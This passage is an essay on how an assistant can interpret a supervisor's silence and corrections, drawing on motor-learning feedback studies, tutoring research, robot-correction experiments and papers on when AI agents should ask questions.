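A learner may need hundreds of actions to work out how often its trainer stays silent, and it has to start again when her habits change. She could instead tell it what her silence means. The expense supervisor might say, "If I haven't commented by Friday, I've checked the entry and it's fine." The assistant could then interpret the 98 entries that drew no comment in week 10 without estimating her habits, as long as it knows whether she keeps her word.

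On this view, silence is ambiguous only until someone says what it means. For example, a committee chair may announce that the minutes will stand unless someone objects by noon. Without that announcement, she couldn't tell from the members' silence what they thought of the minutes.

### Telling people the rule

The cleanest tests come from research on motor learning, which studies how people acquire physical skills. In a typical experiment, people try to complete an arm movement in exactly 500 milliseconds and then hear how far off they were. In *Cognitive Learning Strategies to Mimic Knowledge of Results Manipulations*, Kirazci (1998) quotes Bilodeau and Bilodeau's 1958 statement that the absence of such feedback "does not usually signify anything at all". Under bandwidth feedback, however, people know they will hear about an error only when it exceeds a set tolerance, so silence means "good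 enough".

Kirazci describes an experiment by Sherwood in which people had to bend an elbow in 200 milliseconds. One group got feedback only when they missed the target time by more than 10%, which happened on 31% of practice attempts. When the feedback stopped, this group was more consistent than people who had got it after every attempt. But the group had also received less feedback, which can help learning regardless of what silence means.

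Lee and Carnahan (1990), in *Bandwidth Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, separated the two explanations with yoked controls. They paired each person in a bandwidth group with a control who got feedback on the same attempts, however well the control had done. The bandwidth groups, with tolerances of 5% and 10%, made smaller and less variable errors than the controls during the 60 practice attempts, and were still more consistent in a later test without feedback.

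But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the rule. A control's silences had nothing to do with her own accuracy, so she couldn't have learned from them. She might also hear that she was 2 milliseconds fast and adjust her movement needlessly.

Badets and Blandin (2005), in *Observational Learning*, came closer. Their 28 participants watched someone else practice a timing task and heard about his errors only when they fell outside a set tolerance. One group knew that the feedback covered only incorrect attempts, while the other got feedback on the same attempts without knowing this. In tests 10 minutes and 24 hours later, the informed group performed the task more consistently and, to a lesser extent, more accurately. The uninformed group could in principle have worked out the rule, since it heard only about large errors. The experiment is small, but it suggests that telling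 people the rule works better than leaving them to infer it.

People can also learn the opposite rule, that silence means a miss. Cauraugh, Chen and Radlo (1993), in *Effects of traditional and reversed bandwidth knowledge of results on motor learning*, divided 48 people into a normal bandwidth group, a reversed group that used this rule, and a yoked control group for each. Both bandwidth groups were more accurate than their controls in the final test. The normal group changed their timing after hearing a number, while the reversed group changed theirs after silence.

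In the normal version, the clearest benefit is usually consistency. *Effects of bandwidth knowledge of results by components* (Lucas, Carvalho and Ugrinowitsch, 2019) explains that silence tells people they needn't change their plan. Silence would therefore also encourage someone who is always 20 milliseconds late to stay late if the tolerance is 25 milliseconds. But learners can still aim for an exact target when the feedback has a tolerance. *Effects of Bandwidth Goals and Bandwidth Knowledge of Results on Motor Learning* (Lee and Maraj, 1994) gave some people an exact target time and others an acceptable range, and bandwidth feedback helped with either goal. An assistant can likewise aim to get every cent right while its supervisor mentions only errors above $5.

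Some experiments found no benefit. Kirazci's own bandwidth group did no better in later tests than people who had received feedback every time. Lucas and colleagues had people press four keys in a set rhythm, and gave one group error figures only for intervals that were off by more than 15%, with a zero marking the others as correct. That group did no better than one that got figures for every interval, perhaps because it had to process corrections and approvals at the same time. An expense entry also has several parts, so if the supervisor corrects the category and doesn't mention the date, the assistant needs to know whether she accepted the date or stopped reading at the category.

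In all these experiments, the researchers could measure each error in milliseconds and apply the rule every time. The results show that learners can use a rule about silence, but not that a busy supervisor can keep to one.

### When the tolerance changes

Supervisors may have good reason to widen the tolerance or to keep it from narrowing. In *Using Bandwidth Knowledge of Results to Alter Relative Frequencies* (Goodwin and Meeuwsen, 1995), 120 people practiced either with feedback on every attempt or with a tolerance that stayed at 10%, shrank or expanded. In a test without feedback two days later, people who had received frequent feedback at the end of practice did as badly as those who had received it throughout.

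But if the supervisor doesn't announce the change, the rule becomes misleading. Suppose a learner aims for 500 milliseconds, and its errors follow a bell curve around the target with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. With a 25-millisecond tolerance, it gets feedback on about 40% of its attempts. The supervisor then doubles the tolerance to 50 milliseconds without saying so, and feedback drops to about 10%. A learner that still assumes the old tolerance will conclude that the spread of its errors has halved, because that would have produced the same drop. But it hasn't improved, and about a third of its silent attempts would have drawn feedback under the old tolerance.

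An unstated habit can change in the same way, but a learner that has only estimated the habit has reason to doubt its estimate. The learner trusts a stated rule more, so an unannounced change does more damage. The expense assistant would still treat an entry as checked on Friday because the supervisor once said it would be, long after she had begun to spot-check.

### Learners that show what they think

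The learner can speak too. A supervisor who can't see what it has understood may stop too early or explain the wrong thing.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, asked 87 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring in the bin of the same shape. Each person first taught a learner that gave no feedback, then one that moved toward the bin it expected before the object went to the correct one. Depending on the group, the learner had no initial preference, strongly preferred the nearest bin, or couldn't take shape into account.

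| Learner | What it learned when it showed its guesses | Teacher's estimate of what it understood |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | About the same | More accurate for both rules |
| Prefers the nearest bin | More | No clear change |
| Can't use shape | Less | More accurate for the shape rule |

With the last two learners, teachers gave more examples from the outer ring once they could see the mistakes. This helped the learner whose preference could be changed. No number of examples could have taught the other learner the shape rule, but its teachers kept trying until they realized this. Everyone taught the silent learner first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, but it wouldn't explain why only one kind of learner learned more.

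Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a real robot that looked at the bin it expected, without explaining the gaze to them. Nine students realized that the gaze had to do with what the robot believed about the sorting rule. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and they got none of the benefits of the gaze. A learner's signals evidently need explaining as much as a supervisor's silence does.

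The expense assistant could state its rule, "I file conference fees under training", at the top of its weekly report. The supervisor might never notice one misfiled fee among 100 entries, but she could object to that sentence in a few seconds.

### When a question is worth asking

A statement still leaves it to the supervisor to respond, whereas a question requests an answer. *CAPTURE* (2026) concerns agents that have to decide whether an apparent change in a user's preferences is real. It proves limits on how well an agent can do this from the evidence it already has, then points out that the limits don't apply to an agent that can ask, because the answer is new evidence. In its simplified model, the agent should ask when

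e > κ + ε

Here e is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, κ is how bad a question is relative to an error, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. If a question is a tenth as bad as an error and 2% of answers are wrong, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a 12% chance of being wrong.

But guessing is less risky when the supervisor may correct a wrong guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that accounts for such corrections. The agent generates several possibilities for what the user wants, simulates how she would answer a question and how she would correct an action, and asks only if asking has a higher net expected value than acting. On a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while an agent trained specifically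 to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test, when corrections were easy to make, REVOIR often acted first and let the user correct it.

Language models played the users in these tests, and REVOIR assumes that a user who doesn't correct an action has accepted it. For a supervisor who is correcting less, this assumption makes acting look too cheap. Suppose the expense assistant is 80% sure of a category. A question costs the supervisor 1 minute, a correction costs 2, and an error that nobody catches costs the company the equivalent of 10. The expected cost of filing without asking is

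0.2 × (2d + 10(1 − d))

where d is the detection rate. At week 1's rate of 90%, this comes to 0.56 minutes, so the assistant should file the entry and wait for a correction. At week 10's rate of 40%, it comes to 1.36 minutes, so it should ask. An assistant that is equally unsure in both weeks therefore has more reason to ask in week 10, when the supervisor seems to need it least. (It will be unsure about fewer entries by then, so it may still ask less overall.)

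Other work examines in more detail when a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort of answering it. Their method matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds across four kinds of task, from a guessing game to medical diagnosis. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) consider systems that use correlations between preferences to infer what a user wants. Such inferences can be systematically biased, and asking the user can reduce the bias.

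Timing also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. In one set of tool-using tasks, agents without a clear goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. This rose to 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% if they learned it three-tenths of the way through. By seven-tenths, learning the goal no longer helped. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

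In a separate test of 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models from 2025 decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, with the first question coming about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the assistant is unsure whether the date format still matters, it should ask before it starts the month's report.

It could also look for the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. An agent can search old records, ask, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

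pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of finding the answer in the next search falls from 30% to 21%, 14% and 8%, so the agent should eventually stop searching and ask. The agent may also do better to ask early and keep working, because it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A withdrawn question still interrupts the person, but they don't have to answer it.

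Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is always best, since one agent's question can delay another's. Their rule, which estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules in simulations. They assume that search results are correct. The expense assistant can't assume this if the old records are its own, because its past reports contain the errors that nobody caught.

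### What an agreement could say

"No comment by Friday" could mean "I've checked this" or just "carry on", which the supervisor can say without having looked at anything. If she means only "carry on", the assistant may keep filing conference fees under training, but it shouldn't count the category as confirmed. A workable agreement might read:

- For receipts under $100 in categories I've already confirmed, carry on unless you hear from me. Ask before filing anything else.
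- Every Friday, send me a list of the rules you've used, with new ones at the top. I'll mark the ones I've checked. If I don't mark a rule, I haven't looked at it.
- I'll tell you when I change how much I review.

The mark separates entries the supervisor accepted from entries she never saw. The Friday list would expose a wrong rule, even one that causes errors she never notices in single entries, such as the wrong client code. It wouldn't expose a mistyped amount, so she would still need to check some receipts.

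A supervisor can give notice of a change in one sentence. If she says that from Monday she will check a random tenth of entries, and she catches 90% of the errors in those, she will stay silent about a wrong entry 91% of the time. The assistant then knows that her silence favors an entry being correct by only about 1.1 to 1, and it needn't work this out from months of missing comments.

### Broken agreements

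Skeptics expect people to ignore an assistant that asks too often. Wang, Liu and Wang cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees had built tools to sort through competing requests from their agents. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that robots' questions can frustrate their teachers, because the teachers lose control of the lesson. Sending questions together on Friday would reduce interruptions, but some questions would still go unanswered, and the agreement has to cover those. In the experiment *Reduction of Feedback Availability Limits Self-Control Effects*, learners could request feedback after any attempt but could get it on only half. After the others, a message told them that the virtual coach was unavailable, so they had no reason to mistake the missing feedback for approval. A rule that an unanswered question leaves the receipt pending could protect an assistant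 from the same mistake.

Approval without reading is harder to deal with. Suppose the supervisor marks every list as checked, whether or not she has read it, and catches 90% of the wrong rules in the lists she reads. If she reads every list, her mark is 10 to 1 evidence that a rule is right. If she skips one list in five, the ratio falls to 3.6 to 1, and if she skips half, it falls to 1.8 to 1, which is hardly better than her silence in week 10. The assistant would see a full column of check marks in all three cases. It could replace some of the check marks with a choice, such as "Should conference fees go under training or travel?" She can't answer that by approving the whole list, though she can still pick an answer without thinking.

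People also forget what they agreed to, or leave the job, so an agreement can have an end date. After that date, an entry without a comment counts as unchecked until the supervisor renews the terms. Renewing them every month takes her a minute or so and gives her a regular chance to report changes, for example that she stopped reading the Friday lists in March.

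## Whether human teachers withdraw help as competence grows

Unless a learner and its supervisor have agreed on what silence means, the learner has to guess from how supervisors usually behave. If people reliably help less as a learner gets better, a drop in help is good evidence of progress. Teachers are an obvious group to check because they are supposed to withdraw help as students improve.

### A wooden pyramid

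The classic evidence comes from a toy designed by David Wood, a set of 21 wooden blocks that fit together with pegs and holes to make a pyramid. Any peg fits any hole, so there are many ways to get it wrong. Wood (1986), in *Aspects of Teaching and Learning*, reports that four-year-olds can't build the pyramid if left to themselves, but can do most or all of it alone after good teaching.

In the 1976 scaffolding study, one tutor taught children aged three, four and five to build the pyramid. According to student revision notes on Coggle, a diagram-sharing site, the three-year-olds did about 10% of the building steps without help, the four-year-olds 50% and the five-year-olds more than 75%. According to the same notes, showing a child what to do worked 40% of the time with three-year-olds and 80% with five-year-olds, while telling them worked 18% and 57% of the time. These figures are second-hand,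 but they suggest that the older children needed less help and were better able to follow spoken instructions.

Wood sorts help into five levels by how much of the next step the tutor takes over. The last column of the table applies his levels to the expense assistant.

| Level | What the tutor does | With the pyramid | With an expense entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a general prompt | "Now you make something" | "Have another look at this one" |
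| 2 | Says what to do or look for | "Get four big blocks" | "Check who was at the dinner" |
| 3 | Points to what matters | Points to the blocks | Highlights the client's name on the receipt |
| 4 | Prepares the next step | Turns the blocks so that the hole faces the peg | "Is it travel or client entertainment?" |
| 5 | Demonstrates | Joins the blocks | Files the entry herself |

Contingent support follows two rules: the teacher gives more help right after a failure and less after a success. Wood and Middleton let mothers teach their four-year-olds to build the pyramid however they liked, and the mothers' methods varied widely. The children who could do the most alone afterward tended to be those whose mothers had followed the two rules most often.

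If a tutor follows the rules exactly, a learner can infer its own performance from the help she gives. Suppose the expense supervisor has given only level 1 prompts about restaurant receipts for a month, and then tells the assistant to check who was at a dinner. Because she gives more help only after a failure, the assistant has probably misfiled a receipt, and it has no reason to think that its goal has changed. In a similar thought experiment, Wood argues that anyone watching a perfectly contingent tutor with two children could tell which child found the task harder by looking only at the tutor.

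Tutors also choose what to work on next. If a child ignores a suggestion but does something else that is just as useful, Wood thinks the tutor should go along with it and change her own objective. Detailed help may then mean only that she has moved to a new part of the task. It is therefore the most reliable sign of failure when the learner had been managing that step alone. If an assistant has gone a month without corrections, a detailed note about restaurant receipts suggests that it made a mistake. A similar note about its first receipt in a foreign currency doesn't, because that step is new.

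### An experiment that didn't replicate

In 1978, Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton tested the rules in an experiment. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* describes it as a study of just 32 children, eight in each of four groups. One group learned from demonstrations, another from verbal instructions, a third from a mixture of the two, and the fourth from contingent help. The contingent group outscored the others by 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, even the smallest difference would put the average child in the contingent group ahead of more than 99.9% of the comparison group.

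Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds in a preregistered study. This time contingent teaching made no detectable difference to how well the children did on their own afterward. Hendrick adds that the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978, but the eight children in the original contingent group had attempted the task far more often than the children in the replication. A group that small may have been unusually keen by chance.

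Smit told Hendrick that many of the children lost attention and that their language ability varied widely, which may have kept them from benefiting. She wrote to Wood, who replied that young children's surroundings have changed a lot, but that preschoolers should still be able to learn the task. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says the study doesn't show that scaffolding never works. She thinks its success depends on the timing and amount of help, which a simple rule doesn't capture.

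The failed replication casts doubt on whether contingent help makes children learn more, which matters more to teachers than to a learner trying to interpret its supervisor. A tutor who follows the rules still gives more help to a child who is failing, so the amount of help she gives shows how the child is doing, even if another method would teach just as well.

For that purpose, how closely tutors follow the rules matters most. Wood's 1986 chapter reports that the trained tutor in the original experiment followed them about 85% of the time. Smit and colleagues give 70% for that tutor and 68.9% for their own tutors. All of these tutors were trained, and they taught one child at a time on a task with a single solution.

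### How often teachers follow the rules

Withdrawing help as students grow more competent is much harder in a classroom. Van de Pol and colleagues studied 30 Dutch social studies teachers, whose 768 students, aged 12 to 15, worked in small groups on a project about the European Union. They rated how much control the teacher took in each turn of conversation, from 0 (leaving the group) to 5 (giving the answer). They counted a turn as contingent if control rose after a poor answer or fell after a good one.

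In one of their examples, a teacher asks what "internal market" means, and a student answers that it has to do with the market on Sunday. A contingent teacher asks whether the student can relate the term to the European Union and trade. Another teacher says "Okay, please continue working" and leaves. She stops helping right after a wrong answer, and the group may well conclude that the answer was right.

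At the start of the project, about 43% of the teachers' turns were contingent. Seventeen of the teachers then had a two-hour session on scaffolding and watched videos of their own lessons with a researcher, and their share rose to 87%. Among the 13 teachers without this training, the share was 45% at the end. The difference is large, although the percentages come from only two conversations per teacher per lesson and the main rater knew which teachers had been trained.

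Suppose that in these classes the share of contingent turns is the same after good and poor answers, and that half of the remaining turns change the help in the wrong direction while the other half leave it unchanged. An untrained teacher would then reduce her help after 43% of good answers and 28.5% of poor ones. A drop in help would be only about 1.5 times as likely after a good answer as after a poor one, so it would give a student little evidence that she had answered well. That ratio is close to the 1.7 to 1 for the expense supervisor's silence in week 10. For a trained teacher, the figures would be 87% and 6.5%, or about 13 to 1.

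van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, in *Teacher Scaffolding in Small-Group Work*, describe scaffolding in classrooms as rare. Wood agrees that contingent tutoring is uncommon and calls it an ideal that is "almost impossible to achieve in practice". The tutor has to remember how much help she gave last time and whether it worked, and she has to resist stepping in when she can see the answer. When a learner doesn't understand, tutors often repeat what they have just said with more detail, which can make it harder to follow.

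A tutor also has to find out what the learner understands, and asking isn't always enough. Wood describes two six-year-olds who had to decide whether they had enough money to buy something. The girl counted a 10-pence coin and some pennies as "10, 11, 12" and so on up to 15, and asked the boy whether he agreed. He hesitated, she counted again, and he said yes. On his turn, he counted the 10-pence coin as one penny and decided they couldn't afford an 18-pence eraser. If she had stopped helping when he agreed, she would have stopped too early. She explained again and let him try, and the next day he could do a range of similar problems alone.

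Asking more questions can make it harder to find out what learners know. Wood reports that the more questions teachers ask, the less children say, and that children rarely volunteer ideas beyond the answer when questions come in quick succession.

The training in van de Pol and colleagues' study also left students working alone for longer. Groups taught by the trained teachers went from about 5 minutes alone at a time to more than 9, while the other groups stayed at just under 4. The researchers had expected something like this, because a teacher who first finds out what one group understands takes longer to reach the next. The trained teachers' help became a better guide to how students were doing, but their absences also grew longer, for a reason that had little to do with any one group's progress. A group would have been wrong to take 9 minutes of silence from the teacher as a sign that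 it was doing well, and would have learned more from whether she gave more or less help once she arrived.

Contingent help alone made no detectable difference to students' scores on either of two tests. When the researchers took students' effort into account, highly contingent help went with bigger gains on one test if groups worked alone for long periods between teacher visits, while less contingent help went with bigger gains if the teacher came often. Students also appreciated the support more when it was more contingent.

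### Fading by timetable

Martin and colleagues observed two sixth-grade classes using a printed science journal that gave every pupil less support as the unit went on. The teachers, given the pseudonyms Mrs. Lewis and Mr. Green, might or might not make up for the lost support. The classes spent ten weeks learning physics by designing a roller coaster. In the first three experiments, pupils chose a hypothesis from three options and filled in partly completed data tables. In the last three, they had to write their own hypotheses and set up blank tables.

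The researchers watched 50 videos of class discussions and recorded how often each teacher used different kinds of support.

| What the teacher did | Mrs. Lewis | Mr. Green |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the whole class's understanding | 52.6% of the time | 31.3% |
| Added to the printed materials | 44.7% | 9.6% |
| Handed work over to pupils | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| Gave everyone the same fixed support | 27.3% | 48.4% |

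Mrs. Lewis was more responsive throughout, but neither teacher's behavior changed significantly as the journal's support faded. In both classes, the pupils' reports on the experiments improved when the support went from high to medium, then got worse when it went from medium to low. Mrs. Lewis's pupils ended at about their starting level, and Mr. Green's ended well below theirs. His pupils did worst when they had the least printed help, so one who took the blank table as a sign of having mastered data tables could easily have been wrong.

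Pupils given a blank table didn't always get less help, either. Before the last experiment, Mr. Green held up the journal and told the class which variables to write beside the table. If his pupils then wrote them correctly, they showed only that they could follow his instructions.

The study included only two teachers, so it can't establish that Mrs. Lewis's responsiveness caused her pupils' better reports. The later experiments also covered harder material, which may explain some of the decline. On a separate test of scientific reasoning, both classes improved by similar amounts.

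Software, like paper materials, can give help on a fixed schedule. Wood found that all the commercial tutoring programs he looked at waited for a set time or a set number of failed attempts before offering help. He admits he can't say in advance how long a tutor should let a particular learner struggle.

### Whether less feedback teaches better

A teacher may also cut back because she believes that less feedback produces better learning. In research on physical skills, the guidance hypothesis (Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter, 1984) predicts that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but harms how much learners retain, because they come to rely on it. A coach who accepts this has a reason to say less even if the learner hasn't improved.

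The evidence for the hypothesis has weakened. In *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?*, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer analyzed 40 studies and found the predicted pattern only under particular conditions, such as long practice on laboratory tasks in which people adjusted a movement to hit a target value. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) covered 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback at any stage, and concluded that the studies were far too small to detect one reliably.

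*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* followed a preregistered plan. Its researchers found 74 suitable articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, with 1,145 participants, because many articles lacked the necessary data. In tests about a day after practice, people who had received less feedback did better by 0.21 standard deviations. That would put the average person with reduced feedback ahead of about 58% of those who had received feedback after every attempt. In tests straight after practice, the advantage was 0.06 standard deviations. The hypothesis predicts that the benefit of less feedback grows with time, but the difference between the two results could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

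These results give no strong reason to think that reducing feedback does much good or much harm in this kind of task, though they don't prove that it's harmless. Marschall and colleagues conclude that teachers needn't comment on every attempt. If they're right, a supervisor can safely say less even before the learner is ready to work alone, so her silence is a weaker sign that the learner is competent.

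In many of these experiments, feedback followed a schedule set in advance, such as a comment after every second attempt or fewer comments in each block of practice. The participants got less feedback whether or not they had improved. (Bandwidth feedback is an exception, because there the size of the error decides whether people hear anything.)

### Help that comes only on request

Learners often decide for themselves when to get help. Wood cites Gordon Wells's recordings of three-year-olds at home, in which the children started 70% of the exchanges with their parents. If a child gets less help because she has stopped asking, she may have become more capable or she may have lost interest.

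Wood and Wood also let learners decide when to get help from QUADRATIC, their algebra program, because they couldn't find a sensible time for it to wait before helping. Unlike a human tutor, the program could apply the rules about giving more or less help every time.

Even so, its help was only a rough guide to competence. Among 42 pupils, those with lower scores on an earlier algebra test tended to get more explicit help, but the correlation was −0.49, so the average level of help accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. The number of requests was a weaker guide, with a correlation of −0.34. Wood and Wood could account for 63% of the variation by combining requests with errors and working speed. An observer judging how a pupil is doing should therefore look at the pupil's work as well as the help.

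Requests for help may be a poor guide partly because the pupils who need it most don't always ask. Wood summarizes research in which children who knew less were less likely to seek help when in trouble, and less able to use it when they got it. He also thinks young children often believe they understand an instruction when they don't. This can be useful because it gets them to attempt things they can't yet do, but they need someone nearby who notices when the attempt fails.

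In QUADRATIC, pupils who started with less knowledge tended to learn more if they asked for help instead of risking an error. Across the whole group, though, pupils who waited longer before asking learned more than others with similar prior knowledge. These are correlations, so we can't tell from the program's records whether waiting helped or whether more thoughtful pupils happened to wait.

An assistant whose supervisor only answers questions should be especially careful about what it concludes from a month with few corrections. It asks about the entries it is unsure of, so if it is confident about a wrong client code, it won't ask, and the supervisor will say nothing about that code, just as with the correct ones.

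## How people supervise robots and AI agents that get better

Teachers are supposed to withdraw help as a pupil improves, but people who supervise machines seldom plan to. They step in when they think something is going wrong. How often they step in depends on how well the machine works, how strict they are and how closely they watch, and a better machine can change all three.

### Earlier corrections for a better robot

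In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put colored shapes into holes of the same color. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time to guide it. Half had a weak robot that would have succeeded in 25% of its attempts if left alone, and half had a strong one that would have succeeded in 75%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan, and everyone got the full bonus.

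The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going. Illegible motion started toward the wrong holes.

The researchers expected people to trust the strong robot and wait longer before correcting it. With predictable and legible motion, they did the opposite.

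| Motion | Robot | Average time before a correction | Share of the path still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Weak | 14.3 seconds | 5% |
| Predictable | Strong | 13.5 seconds | 14% |
| Legible | Weak | 14.8 seconds | 4% |
| Legible | Strong | 13.6 seconds | 16% |

People typically let the weak robot get almost to the end before they moved it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt, but expected more of the strong robot and reacted to its first sign of trouble. This fits the advantage model's prediction that people criticize a good learner's errors more sharply, although an early correction isn't necessarily a sharp one.

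The difference is only about a second, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating some 1,950 corrections as independent, though they came from 60 people, with only 10 people for each combination of robot and motion. The two groups may also have corrected different kinds of attempts. If people sometimes grabbed the strong robot early when it was heading for the right hole, those corrections would lower its average time. Neither robot got better during the study, so the study can't show how one person adjusts as a robot improves.

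### Error rates that don't add up

According to the preprint, people also failed to correct the weak robot in 11.3% of the cases where it was about to fail, and the strong robot in 2.8%. Among the attempts they left uncorrected, the weak robot failed in 4.1% and the strong robot in 7.1%.

The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and that failures made up 4.1% of the attempts they left uncorrected. These figures can't both be right. Each person saw the robot head for 48 failures and 16 successes. Missing 11.3% of the failures would leave an average of 5.4 uncorrected, alongside at most 16 successes, so at least a quarter of the uncorrected attempts would be failures. The paper averages each person's percentage, which can give a different result from pooling all the attempts. But even if a few people had missed every failure and everyone else had missed none,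 the average would be about 8.5%.

The numbers fit much better if the paper swapped the two measures:

| Per person, if the measures were swapped | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 48 | 16 |
| Share of failures missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Failures missed | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Successes left alone | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Failures as a share of uncorrected attempts | 11% | 2.6% |
| Figure the paper gives for missed failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |

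A count in the paper's appendix is further evidence that the two miss rates were swapped. The appendix lists 1,411 corrections of the weak robot, which is closer to the about 1,391 expected if people missed 4.1% of its failures than to the about 1,287 expected if they missed 11.3%. A swap would reverse the finding, because people would then have missed a larger share of the strong robot's failures.

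The rate of unnecessary corrections is doubtful too. According to the paper, people corrected 9.8% of the strong robot's successes and 2.0% of the weak one's. Adding the failures they caught gives at least 588 corrections of the strong robot, but the appendix lists 539. Some corrections may be missing from that count, but until somebody recalculates the rates from the raw data, we can't use them to tell whether people miss more of a good robot's errors or of a bad one's. The timing measurements don't use these rates.

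### Waiting for progress

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined when 120 participants corrected a robot arm. Only 6.5% of first corrections came before the arm had covered 70% of its path. A model that used seven features of the motion over time, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the target, predicted corrections better than one that used only the efficiency of the path. People evidently decide when to step in based on the robot's earlier motion as well as what it is doing at that moment.

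In the Q-OIL study, where the robots really were learning, people likewise tended to take over when progress stalled. Teegavarapu and colleagues turn this pattern into a simple rule, in which a takeover becomes likely when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

V measures how close the robot is to success, k is how far back the supervisor looks, and δ is the least progress she will accept.

Suppose she wants V to rise by at least 0.05 over 20 steps. A weak robot that gains 0.06 in that time but loses 0.03 through a slip falls short, so she takes over. A good robot gains 0.20, and the same slip leaves it at 0.17, so she does nothing. It could make five such slips, and she would take over only after a sixth. Under this rule, she corrects a weak robot for errors that she lets pass in a good one.

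Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that people were stricter with the strong robot. An arm heading for the wrong hole will fail unless somebody moves it, while a robot that fumbles a grasp can often try again. A supervisor might well react faster to a good robot's serious mistakes and ignore more of its small ones, though neither study tested this directly.

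Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from success than when the person took control. People also sometimes preferred another way of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. As a robot improves, a larger share of the remaining corrections may reflect such preferences, so it shouldn't assume that each one marks an error.

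Teegavarapu and colleagues also have some evidence that a robot that learns better needs less help. Two versions of a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. People took over from one version 36 times during training, and it never completed the whole task afterward, while the other had 17 takeovers and completed the task half the time. Each version was trained only once, so this is only an illustration.

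### Does feedback decline as a program learns?

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), had students train a program that learned with TAMER to play Tetris by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers' main hypothesis was that people who knew they were teaching would cut their feedback sharply once the program played reasonably well. For comparison, the researchers told a second group to critique a recording of a program learning.

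The 27 teachers and 30 critics gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, and a statistical comparison favored "no difference" by more than 4 to 1. The paper plots feedback frequency over the session but doesn't report a test of whether it fell, although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that people give less feedback over time.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. In the first experiment, the students were told to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move. In the second, they were told to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the program, and they gave less feedback even though the program was almost identical. Similarly, the expense assistant's supervisor might comment much less if her manager told her to "flag anything important" instead of "check the entries", even if the assistant's work was the same.

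The second experiment also tested whether people give more feedback when a program behaves badly. In one group, the program deliberately chose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback dropped off. Across all 79 participants, this had no significant effect on how often people gave feedback. Among the 36 in the analysis of successful trainers, the misbehaving program got slightly more feedback than one that always played its best move, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

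Knox and colleagues describe this as the first causal link between misbehavior and a teacher's attention. That claim is strong for a marginal result in a group selected for how well its training turned out. The misbehavior also hurt learning. Across all participants, the programs that always played their best move learned to play better than those that misbehaved.

### When the work looks fine

A supervisor may also stop correcting a system because she has stopped checking its work, which researchers call automation complacency. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explains that people become complacent because they give less attention to whatever is automated. People also find substitutes for reading a coding agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat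 an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors when nothing draws attention to them. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible fault that failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a silent fault that passed them. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

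Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), almost exactly the expense supervisor's detection rate in week 10. If we assume that people always accept correct code, we can calculate how strong their acceptance is as evidence that the code is correct.

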